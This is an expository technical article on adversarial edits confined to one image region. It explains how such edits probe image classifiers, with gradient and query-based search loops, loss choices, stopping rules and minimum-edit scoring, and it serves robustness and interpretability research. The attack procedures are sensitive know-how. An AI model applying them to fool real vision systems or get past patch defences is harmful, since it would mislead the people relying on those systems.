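# Adversarial edits confined to one image region, and what they show about a model's decision

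## What a region-restricted edit is and what it can be asked

A region-restricted edit alters only the pixels inside a chosen area of a digital image, using content that an optimisation procedure has selected to change an image classifier's output. The technique grew out of research on attacks against classifiers, but it is also used to study them, because whether the procedure succeeds and how large a change it needs depend on how the classifier's decision varies with that part of the image. A successful edit shows that altering the region can change the decision, but not that the classifier relied on the region to reach its original decision.

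### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "tennis ball". Each pixel is represented by three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled pictures. They are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

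Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z_i(x) for the raw score, or logit, that the network computes for each class i on an input x. A last step, the softmax, turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the decision depends only on which raw score is highest.

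The margin is the winning class's score minus the next-highest score. If "dog" scores 9 and the runner-up, "cat", scores 7, the margin is 2. During an edit, the margin is still measured from the original class, so it remains the score for "dog" minus the highest score among all other classes. It is zero at a tie and negative once the decision has flipped.

The gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the margin rises or falls when that value increases slightly. For a small change δ, the new margin is roughly

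M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + ∇M(x)·δ,

where the last term multiplies each change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. Small changes therefore accumulate. If 10,000 pixel values each have a gradient entry of size 0.02, and each moves by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the margin falls by about 2, which is the dog's whole lead.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly visible change to a picture, found by maximising the network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. An untargeted search looks for a change that produces any wrong class, while a targeted search looks for one that produces a chosen class. The size of the change is usually measured with a norm. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the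 straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that deep networks share this weakness with linear classifiers, which only weight the pixels and add them up. Untrained networks can have it too. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, and chose the weights at random. They proved that, under some conditions on depth, width and the network's non-linear steps, one gradient step very probably flips the decision. For a typical input x of d numbers, the length of the step is of order ‖x‖/√d, a tiny fraction of the input's length. Their result concerns changes to the whole input, but it is also relevant to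 confined edits. A network that has learned nothing about dogs or grass can still have adversarial examples, so a flip alone is poor evidence of what a network has learned.

### The mask and the two forms of edit

A mask m confines the change δ to one region. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image, with ones marking the pixels that may change. Multiplying m and δ entry by entry, written m⊙δ, sets δ to zero outside the region. There are two ways to apply the masked change.

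An additive edit leaves the original pixels in place and adds to them:

x′ = x + m⊙δ.

A patch replacement discards the original pixels in the region and writes new ones:

x′ = (1−m)⊙x + m⊙δ.

Suppose a row of four grey pixels has the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), and the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) allows changes only to the middle two. An additive edit of +0.03 and −0.03 gives (0.2, 0.53, 0.47, 0.9), which looks almost the same as before. A replacement with white and black gives (0.2, 1, 0, 0.9).

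*Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that takes small gradient steps within one region. Software first divided each picture into segments, and the attack then edited one large segment at a time. In one photograph, an edit within a single blossom changed the label from "flower" to "wolf spider". In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) instead replaced the pixels in a 42 by 42 square, about 2% of the picture, near a corner where it was unlikely to cover the main object. Their procedure raised the score of a chosen target class while lowering that of the leading class. Work on defences describes the attacker the same way. *CertMask* (2025), for example, assumes a rectangle of known size, at any position, with arbitrary content.

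With no limit on δ, additive edits and replacements can produce exactly the same images, since one can always add the difference between the new pixels and the old. In practice, additive edits are usually kept small in some norm, so most of the original content survives. A replacement may be as visible as the attacker likes, and Karmon and colleagues also tried values outside the valid range for pixels, which they compared to shining a bright torch into someone's eye. If a small additive edit flips the decision, then the decision is sensitive to slight changes in what the region already contains. A flip under replacement shows only that some content placed there would change the decision.

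### Searching for the content or searching for the region

Occlusion is the older way of testing a region. The experimenter covers part of the picture with something fixed, rather than searching for content to put there, and observes the model's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label became "tennis ball".

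Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, kept the fixed fill and let a computer search for the region. The fill was a constant colour, random noise or a blur. In what they call the deletion game, the computer looks for the smallest area whose removal sharply lowers the probability of the class:

minimise λ‖1−m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

Here Φ applies the fill to the picture x₀, f_c is the probability of class c, and λ sets the penalty for each deleted pixel. Their mask convention is reversed, so a one keeps the pixel. The preservation game is to find the smallest area that maintains the probability when everything else is deleted. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) calls the two results the smallest deletion region and the smallest supporting region.

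Even with a fixed fill, the search can produce a mask whose shape is itself an adversarial pattern. Fong and Vedaldi found that when the mask could take any shape, it formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup in one photograph, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. To counter this, they favoured smooth masks and shifted the mask at random during the search.

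The best-known development of this approach is the extremal perturbation, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) introduced in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They objected that the earlier formula mixes the score, the area and the smoothness of the mask, which have no common unit, so they fixed the area instead. For a given area, say 10% of the picture, they find the smooth mask that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred. They repeat the search for other areas, and the extremal mask is the smallest one that reaches a set score, normally that of the untouched picture. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image sharp produced a higher score than the whole image did.

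In a region-restricted edit, the experimenter fixes the mask and the computer searches for the content to put there. An extremal perturbation does the reverse, searching for the part of the picture that best supports the class against a blurred background. The result of an edit covers all the content that the search was able to try in the chosen region. This method measures the adversarial effects that Fong and Vedaldi worked to suppress.

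### Four questions about one region

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", and we draw a mask around a patch of grass beside the dog. We can ask four different questions about that patch.

| Question | What the test alters | What counts as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the patch change the decision? | The patch, with optimised content | Some content makes the label something other than "dog" |
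| Did the patch contribute to the decision? | The patch, with ordinary content such as paving | The margin for "dog" shrinks |
| Is the patch necessary? | The patch, with ordinary or neutral content | The label stops being "dog" |
| Is the patch sufficient? | Everything except the patch | The label remains "dog" |

For the grass, an optimiser could plausibly find a pattern that changes the label to "cat". Replacing the grass with paving might lower the "dog" score by a few tenths of a point but leave the label unchanged, and the grass alone would probably not be labelled "dog". For the dog's head, an optimiser might also find a pattern that changes the label. Hiding the head might lower the score a great deal but leave the label unchanged if the body is enough for it, and the head alone might be labelled "dog". The adversarial edit tests only whether a pattern in the region can change the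 label, and in these examples both regions pass that test.

A toy classifier shows exactly how the first two questions differ. Let the margin of "dog" over "cat" be 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is a fur pixel with value 0.8 and x₂ is a pixel of deeply shadowed lawn with value 0. The margin is 1.6, all from the fur. Raising the lawn pixel to 0.6 lowers the margin to −0.2 and flips the decision, although that pixel added nothing to the original sum. Fong and Vedaldi point out that the gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. But the lawn pixel added nothing only if black counts as the absence of content. Compared with a mid-grey of 0.5, the dark pixel raised the margin from 0.1 to 1.6. Any statement about contribution is a comparison with some substitute, and the choice of substitute has to be defended.

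In work on logic-based explanation, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the first question a precise form. It defines a set of inputs as able to change the prediction if some choice of values for that set yields a different class while all other inputs stay fixed. It also limits the distance from the original input, which makes the definition match the search for an adversarial example. The answer can depend on that limit. In the paper's worked example, the original input is (1, 1, 1), and an input belongs to class 1 as long as x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. With no limit, changing any one of the three numbers can flip the class. If the changes may total at most 1 in the L1 norm, only changing x₁ can flip it. An answer to the first question should therefore always state the distance limit. The minimum edit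 size, which is the smallest change inside the mask that flips the class, gives a measurement rather than a yes or no.

An ordinary gradient search that finds no adversarial example may have missed one. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) relies on tools that decide whether an adversarial example exists while chosen inputs stay fixed. When such a tool finds none, there is none within the limit.

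Sufficiency has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, which Huang and Marques-Silva use, a region is sufficient only if the class stays the same for every possible content elsewhere. This reverses the first question, since the dog's pixels are strictly sufficient exactly when no edit to the rest of the picture can change the label. One successful edit to the grass refutes their sufficiency. The loose version requires the class to stay the same for only one choice of content elsewhere. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set all other pixels to zero and found that about 4% of the image was enough, on average, to reproduce the original label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) likewise treats the visible part of a masked image as sufficient if the classification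 does not change.

The loose version can be fragile. Kelly and Chockler show a set of pixels from a photograph that a network labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the full photograph. Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. In another case, the sufficient pixels from a picture of a washbasin kept the right label, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture.

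Kelly and Chockler test whether a region is necessary by covering it, leaving the rest of the image intact and checking whether the class changes. If it does, unrestricted replacement of the region can also change the class, because the neutral fill is one of the contents a replacement may use. But a region that can change the class under unrestricted replacement may not be necessary, as the grass shows. A sufficient region may not be necessary either: the dog's head is enough on its own for the label, but the model still gives that label without it. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such sufficient but unnecessary causes from necessary but insufficient ones, though its "regions" are sets of possible inputs rather than parts of a picture.

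An experimenter who has flipped the label by editing the grass needs more tests before drawing any conclusion about whether the model relies on the grass. Replacing the grass with paving or sand tests whether it contributed to the original label and whether it was necessary. Keeping the grass and replacing everything else tests whether it was sufficient. Running the same adversarial search on another region of equal area shows whether the label is easier to flip through the grass than through that region.

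## Running the search inside a fixed mask

The usual way to find an edit confined to one region is projected gradient ascent. The search shifts the masked pixels slightly in the direction that raises a loss, which grows as the classifier's scores move away from the original class. It then moves any pixel outside the valid range back into it, and repeats. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) describe this loop for square patches in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, and their experiments are good evidence on how long it has to run.

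### The loop step by step

The following steps write new content into a mask m on an image x whose original class is y.

1. Fill δ, an array the size of the image, with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Insert the content: x′ = (1−m)⊙x + m⊙δ.
3. Run the network on x′ (the forward pass) and read off the class scores. If y no longer has the highest score, save x′ as a success.
4. Compute the loss L from the scores.
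5. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels (the backward pass).
6. Multiply the gradient by m, which sets it to zero outside the region.
7. Raise each value in δ by a fixed step α where its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α where the entry is negative.
8. Clip δ, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
9. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out, then restart from step 1 with new random content.

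Steps 5 to 8 fit in one line:

δ ← clip(δ + α·m⊙sign(∇L), 0, 1).

Restarts help because the loss has many local peaks, and a search from one starting point may not reach a higher peak elsewhere. For example, *MRCert* (2026), a paper on defences against patches, used 80 random starts of 150 iterations each, with a step size of 0.05, on square patches 16 or 32 pixels wide in 224 by 224 pixel images. This takes up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

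### Why masking the gradient is an exact projection

In general, projected gradient ascent takes a free step and then replaces the result with the nearest permitted image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P_S(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where f is the loss, η is the step size, S is the set of permitted images and P_S picks the member of S nearest to its input. In a masked search, S contains every image that matches the original outside the mask and has valid pixel values inside it.

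The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel value, and whether an image belongs to S also depends on each value separately, so we can find the nearest permitted image one value at a time. Outside the mask, only the original value is allowed, so the projection restores it. Inside the mask, it clips each value to the valid range. Masking the gradient and then clipping gives the same image, because the pixels outside the mask never change.

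For example, a row of grey pixels has the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), the mask is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the gradient has the signs (+, −, +, −). An unmasked step of 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). The nearest row the mask permits is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9), which a masked step reaches directly. The mask therefore adds no approximation to the search, although the search can still get stuck on a local peak.

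Attacks that divide the gradient by its length before taking a step should apply the mask before dividing. If the region holds 1% of the gradient's squared length, masking after the division shrinks the step to a tenth of its intended length. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels. Setting the changes outside the region to zero and scaling down the rest to fit the budget gives the nearest image that satisfies both the mask and the budget. If pixel values are also clipped to their valid range, the result is still a permitted image, but not always the nearest one.

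### The form of the edit and its goal

For an additive edit, the loop starts from zero or a small random change, and step 2 adds m⊙δ to the image. Step 8 then clips twice, first to the budget (for example, a maximum change of ε per value) and then to the valid range. A small budget keeps the search near the original picture, where the gradient is a fairly good guide. It also shortens the search, because the number of iterations needed is generally proportional to the permitted change and inversely proportional to the step size, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, while a replacement can change a pixel by as much as 1, so by that rule a replacement needs about 32 times as many iterations at the same step size.

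Replacement can put any content in the region. If a thorough search over all possible content fails, the region is much less likely to affect the decision than if a search over faint changes fails. Replacement also treats dark and light regions alike. Luo (2022), in *ExploreADV*, points out that black pixels cannot become darker, so an additive edit to a black car loses part of its intended change to clipping and must alter the other pixels more. Under an additive budget, a black car may therefore seem harder to exploit than a grey road simply because its pixels can only get lighter.

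An untargeted search suits the question of whether editing a region can change the decision at all, and it succeeds far more often than a targeted search. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) drew thin coloured rectangles over roughly 1% of each ImageNet picture and allowed 10,000 queries to the model. Against ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, their untargeted search changed the class of 92.8% of pictures, while their targeted search reached a randomly chosen class for only 31.8%. A targeted search suits a narrower question, such as whether editing the grass can turn "dog" into "cat". Its successes also count as untargeted flips, which Croce and Hein use in their test suite, AutoAttack, by aiming at nine target classes in turn.

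### Cross-entropy or a difference of scores

Rao and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the original class. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where z_i is the raw score of class i and the sum runs over all the other classes. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. The loop above uses only the sign of each entry and can cope with tiny values. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and an entry that rounds to exactly zero has no sign, so its pixel stays where it is.

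Croce and Hein found this in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pictures in ten classes. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant doesn't change any decision, but it made the attack much more effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also identifies rounding and underflow as a fundamental reason attacks with this loss make models look more robust than they are.

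Cross-entropy can also be higher for an edit that fails than for one that flips the decision, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows with a constructed case. For example, suppose there are 1,000 classes, and one edit leaves the original class at a probability of 0.0011 and all the others at about 0.001. The decision has not changed, but the loss is 6.8. A second edit gives the original class 0.4999 and one rival 0.5001, which flips the decision with a loss of 0.69. Rao and colleagues kept the patch with the highest cross-entropy from each run, a rule that would discard the successful edit here. Step 3 of the loop avoids this problem by saving any image that flips the decision.

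An alternative to maximising cross-entropy is to maximise the margin with its sign reversed, which is positive exactly when the decision has flipped. Croce and Hein also propose the difference of logits ratio, which divides this reversed margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. They ran their improved gradient attack on 43 models trained to resist small changes to the whole image. On average, the models classified 54.0% of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack, 49.5% under the reversed margin and 48.5% under the ratio. For L2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

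For an untargeted search inside a mask, a score difference is therefore the better default. Cross-entropy is less troublesome in a targeted search, which tries to raise the target's probability p_t. The coefficient on the target's score is 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start, when the target is unlikely. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a set of attacks that need only the model's scores, uses the score difference, or margin, for untargeted searches and cross-entropy for targeted ones.

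### Searching for the smallest successful edit

Finding the smallest edit in each region that changes the model's decision is often a more useful way to compare regions than maximising the loss within one budget. Luo's ExploreADV finds small edits by combining two existing attacks, with a separate limit on how much each pixel can change. A mask sets that limit to zero for every pixel outside the region.

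The first stage adapts DeepFool, which treats the scores as linear near the current image and calculates the step that would produce a tie with the nearest rival class. For the L∞ norm, every pixel value moves by

|g| / ‖w‖₁,

where g is the score gap to that rival and w is the gradient of the gap. DeepFool repeats this until the class changes, but the resulting edit is usually larger than necessary. The second stage starts from that edit and applies the Brendel and Bethge attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original picture.

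Luo tested the combination on whole images first. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, the average L∞ size of the edit was 0.043 with DeepFool alone and 0.034 with both stages. The combination found the smallest edits of the five methods on six of seven networks. It was also faster than the Brendel and Bethge attack alone, taking 7.6 seconds per image rather than 19.2. Luo attributes the speed to the better starting point. By default, the Brendel and Bethge attack looks for its starting point by trying 1,000 random directions with 1,000 steps in each, while DeepFool needs at most 50 iterations.

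The published procedure works poorly inside a small mask because it calculates the DeepFool step for the whole image, using ‖w‖₁ over every pixel, and only then clips the result to the mask. If the region holds 5% of ‖w‖₁, each step on a linear classifier closes only 5% of the remaining gap, so about 8% of the gap is still open after 50 steps. The search would then report failure even if a modest edit could flip the class. Computing ‖w‖₁ over only the masked pixels fixes this by making the step the right size for the region.

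Luo acknowledges that when DeepFool fails, an adversarial example may not exist or the search may need more iterations. In the region experiments, however, any region where the search fails receives a score of 1.0, the full range of a pixel. A table of these scores should mark failed searches separately, since readers could otherwise mistake 1.0 for a measured edit size. Even a successful search gives only an upper bound on the smallest edit.

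Restarts can improve that bound. *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a search that starts each new run at a random point half as far from the original image as the best edited image found so far. In a masked search, the random point must also differ from the original only inside the mask.

### Models that return only scores

When an online service returns class scores but gives no access to gradients, the search can work by trial and error. Croce and colleagues change part of the patch at random, query the model, and keep the change only if the loss improves. They begin with randomly placed coloured squares, then recolour smaller and smaller squares, and finish by altering single colour channels. Their patch attack also moves the patch, but they use the same framework with a fixed mask for narrow frames around the edge of a picture.

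In one comparison they attacked ImageNet pictures with patches of 20 by 20 pixels and allowed 10,000 queries per picture. Every search could choose the patch's position as well as its content. Against the network VGG, random search succeeded on 87.8% of pictures. Rao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98.3% with true gradients, but only 55.1% when it had to estimate them from scores. So random search missed an edit that existed for at least one picture in ten. Against ResNet the gap was much smaller, with success rates of 79.5% for random search and 82.2% for the attack with true gradients.

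Ho, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *SPARC*, reduce the number of queries by working with superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar content. The method has three stages:

- Software divides the picture into superpixels.
- The attack hides random combinations of them and records the score for the original class, which shows which superpixels matter most to that score.
- It then shifts the colour of the most important superpixels, with one uniform shift for each, until the class changes.

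SPARC changed the predicted class of 99.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an average of 72 queries, including those for the ranking. For targeted attacks, it builds candidate changes from the differences between the original and pictures of the target class. These attacks succeeded on 65.7% of pictures with an average of 1,614 queries, while a method that changes individual pixels succeeded on 99.2% with 9,429.

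SPARC chooses its own regions, so it does not directly test a region that an experimenter has chosen. An experimenter could adapt it by allowing changes only to superpixels inside the mask. The search would take little computation, since each superpixel needs only three numbers, one per colour channel. But it could not produce the fine patterns that a gradient search can, so a failure would leave most of the possible content untested.

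The query limit also affects the success rate. When Gupta and colleagues doubled it from 5,000 to 10,000, targeted success at the 1% setting rose from 20.2% to 31.8% on ResNet-50 and from 43.2% to 69.6% on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Many pictures that would have been counted as resistant at 5,000 queries were therefore vulnerable to a longer search.

### How search effort changed the results of Rao and colleagues

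Rao and colleagues needed a strong attack to train classifiers that withstand patches. They worked with CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Their main patch measured 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the picture, and had to stay outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so it would not hide the object.

The attack can also move the patch. After each update to the patch's content, it tries shifting the patch by two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most. If no shift raises the loss, the patch stays where it is. Trying all four directions multiplies the number of forward passes by five, while trying one random direction doubles it. Moving the patch strengthens the attack, but a test of one chosen region has to keep the patch fixed, because a patch that has moved no longer tests that region.

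Larger patches caused more errors in a normally trained network. On CIFAR-10, the error rate levelled off at a patch size of about 8 by 8 pixels because the attack was already causing errors on nearly every picture. On the traffic signs, the error rate dipped slightly at 11 by 11, perhaps because a patch that large could be placed in fewer positions.

The most useful result for region tests is the paper's table of search effort, which gives the percentage of test images that each of four CIFAR-10 networks misclassified when attacked with patches at random positions.

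| Training of the network | 10 iterations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 iterations, 30 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Patches with random content | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Adversarial patches in one position | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial patches in random positions | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

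All columns but the last use three restarts. For the network trained on adversarial patches in random positions, the error barely changes between 10 and 50 iterations, then more than triples by 1,000. These figures include pictures that the network gets wrong without any patch, about 9.1% of the full test set. Subtracting them leaves the share of pictures that the attack flipped, which rises from roughly 7% to 48%, a larger relative increase.

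The false plateau probably comes from the network's training, which taught it to resist patches made with 25 iterations. Short searches therefore tested for weaknesses that training had already removed. Such searches are enough to fool ordinary networks, but they can make a network with some resistance look far safer than it is.

Raising the number of restarts from 3 to 30, at 100 iterations each, increased the error from 18.1% to 33.0%. Three runs of 1,000 iterations used the same 3,000 gradient steps and reached 57.2%, so long runs were clearly better for this network. For the network trained on patches with random content, many short runs did slightly better, at 99.4% against 97.5%. Each restart also drew a new position for the patch, so the gain from restarts reflects new positions as well as new content.

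Rao and colleagues also tested a patch fixed near the top left corner, which is the closest match to a region test. With 50 iterations and three restarts, the network trained on random patch positions got 13.2% of pictures wrong, only about four points above its error on untouched pictures. With the full search, which combined 30 runs of 100 iterations with three runs of 1,000, the error was 51.0%. Edits to the corner could therefore change the network's decision on a large share of the pictures, although the short search alone would have suggested that they had almost no effect.

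### When to stop

A failed search shows little until further effort stops improving the attack, and the step size should be the first setting to adjust. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) retested a published patch attack on a robot controller that chooses its movements from camera images. With the published step size, the robot still completed a task with a can in 18.5% of trials. With a step 50 times as large and the same number of passes through the training data, it completed the task in only 2.5%. A defence that had recovered 44% of the lost performance against the published patch recovered only 7.3% against the stronger one.

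Croce and Hein's attack adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. In their comparison, ordinary versions of the attack with fixed step sizes tended to level off at a lower loss, whatever the step size.

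*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting success against the number of iterations until the curve flattens, then doubling the iterations as a check. Rao and colleagues' table shows that one doubling may not be enough. Going from 25 to 50 iterations changed the error by 0.1 points, which would have passed the check, but going from 50 to 500 added 21 points. The error was still rising at 1,000 iterations.

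More iterations are not a substitute for more restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a whole-image attack on a CIFAR-10 network in which lengthening the run to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, accuracy was 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

A reasonable stopping rule is to tune the step size, then increase the iterations tenfold and, separately, the restarts tenfold. The search can stop when neither increase changes the flip rate by more than about one percentage point and the lowest margin on the unflipped pictures has stopped falling. The margin can fall for hundreds of iterations before any label changes, so a flat flip rate can be a false plateau. A single picture has no flip rate, so the margin is the only measure to track.

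The last check is to run a different kind of search. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that close relatives of the same gradient attack are unlikely to give very different results, and suggests the Brendel and Bethge attack as an alternative. If the system cleans or filters its input before classifying it, the search should also account for that stage. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks designed with knowledge of the defence could substantially bypass existing defences, although some defences resisted them much better than others.

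When regions are compared, each should get the same number of iterations and restarts, based on what the hardest region needs. It also helps to run the same code with a mask that covers the whole picture. If that search fails too, the problem is probably in the loss, the step size or the gradient, and the failures in smaller regions are not evidence about those regions.

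## Scoring a region by the smallest edit that flips the decision

Measuring the length of the smallest edit to each region that flips the decision is more informative than listing successes and failures. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) based a test of explanations on this length in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. A short length means the decision is very sensitive to changes in the region. It does not measure how much the region's present content added to the original score, and sensitivity and contribution can differ completely even in a classifier with four input pixels.

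### Robustness-S and its paired use

For a classifier f that assigns class y to a picture x, Robustness-S is the length of the smallest change δ that flips the class while leaving every pixel outside the set S alone:

Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ = 0 outside S.

S is the mask, and any norm can measure the change. Hsieh and colleagues used the L2 norm in their experiments.

The smallest edit that flips a decision can be used to test an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its importance. The test takes the map's highest-scoring pixels, say the top 20%, as the supposedly relevant set. One search looks for the smallest edit to those pixels that flips the decision, which should be small if the map is good. A second search edits only the other pixels, and should need a much larger edit to flip the decision.

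Using both measurements catches failures that one would miss. Suppose small edits to either the dog's head or the grass can change the label "dog". A map that highlights only the head passes when the search edits the head, but fails when the search edits the rest of the image, which includes the grass.

Hsieh and colleagues describe the sets that do well on both measurements as loosely necessary and sufficient. "Sufficient" is the more accurate word. If no edit shorter than 0.4 to the rest of the picture flips the label, the relevant pixels are strictly sufficient within that distance. But the fact that a small edit to the relevant pixels flips the label does not show that they are necessary. The size of the smallest edit that flips the label also depends on the area of the set. Adding pixels can never raise it, because every earlier edit is still available.

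### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w gives a four-pixel image x the score w·x, and its decision flips when the score falls to zero. Region A has weights (−3, −4) and two black pixels, (0, 0). Region B has weights (1, 0) and pixels (0.5, 0.2). The score is 0.5, and all of it comes from B.

An edit δ inside a region S changes the score by w_S·δ, where w_S holds the weights of that region. To flip the decision, this change must cancel the margin M, here 0.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w_S·δ is never larger in size than ‖w_S‖₂‖δ‖₂, so any successful edit has a length of at least

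M / ‖w_S‖₂.

The edit δ = −M·w_S/‖w_S‖₂², which points directly against the weights, has exactly this length. In region A the weights have length 5, so the smallest edit has length 0.5/5 = 0.1. It raises the two black pixels to 0.06 and 0.08. In region B the weights have length 1, so the smallest edit has length 0.5. It turns the first pixel black.

Occlusion gives very different results, and they depend on the fill:

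| Test | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 edit that flips the decision | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score after a black fill (0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score after a grey fill (0.5) | −3 | 0.5 |
| Score after a white fill (1) | −6.5 | 1 |

Blacking out B removes the whole score, while blacking out A changes nothing, even though the smallest edit that flips the decision is five times smaller in A. Occlusion changes the score by the weights times the difference between the pixels and the fill, whereas the minimum edit size depends only on the weights and the margin. The margin is the same for every region of a picture, so the ranking of regions by minimum edit size does not depend on what they currently contain. The ranking shows where the decision is most sensitive, and occlusion shows what the current content adds to the score compared with a particular fill.

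The formula ignores the valid range of pixel values. If A had weights (3, 4), the formula would still give 0.1, but the edit would have to make black pixels darker. No valid edit to A could flip the decision, so its minimum would be infinite.

In a neural network, the gradient of the margin replaces the weights, and M/‖∇_S M‖₂ estimates the minimum edit size. The estimate is accurate only while the gradient stays roughly constant, so all but very small edits still require a search.

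### The bias of a fixed fill

Hsieh and colleagues object to occlusion because a fixed fill changes some pixels more than others. A black fill alters bright pixels a lot and dark pixels hardly at all, so a test using it tends to miss a dark-coloured dog. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about grey masks and grey pixels.

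The problem extends to attribution methods that never cover anything. Many of them calculate the importance of pixel i as

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · Kᵢ,

where x′ is a reference picture, often all black, and Kᵢ is some measure of the network's sensitivity. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, averages the gradient along a path from the reference picture to the real one to obtain Kᵢ. Whatever Kᵢ is, a pixel that equals its reference value receives a score of zero, even if it belongs to the main object.

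Other fills also change little in regions that already resemble them. Blurring, for example, does little to an object that is already blurred. Averaging over many reference pictures helps, but Hsieh and colleagues note that pixels close to the typical reference value still receive lower scores.

Their experiments on MNIST, a set of small pictures of white handwritten digits on black, show how large the effect can be. They used the Deletion score, which tracks the class score as the highest-ranked pixels are replaced with a fill, so a lower result is better. SHAP, one of the methods they tested, averages a pixel's effect over many combinations of filled-in pixels, here with black as the fill. When the Deletion test also used black, SHAP had the best result of nine rankings, at 66. When the test used white, SHAP scored 648, worse than a random ranking's 496.

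Robustness-S doesn't require choosing a fill, but it does require choosing a norm, which can also determine how regions rank. In a linear classifier, the smallest L1 edit is the margin divided by the largest absolute weight in the region. At a margin of 1, the smallest L2 edit is 0.17 for a region with weights (3, 3, 3, 3) and 0.2 for one with weights (5, 0, 0, 0), so the region with equal weights is easier to edit. The smallest L1 edits are 0.33 and 0.2, which reverses the order, so the norm should always be reported with the score.

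### Features that matter by their absence

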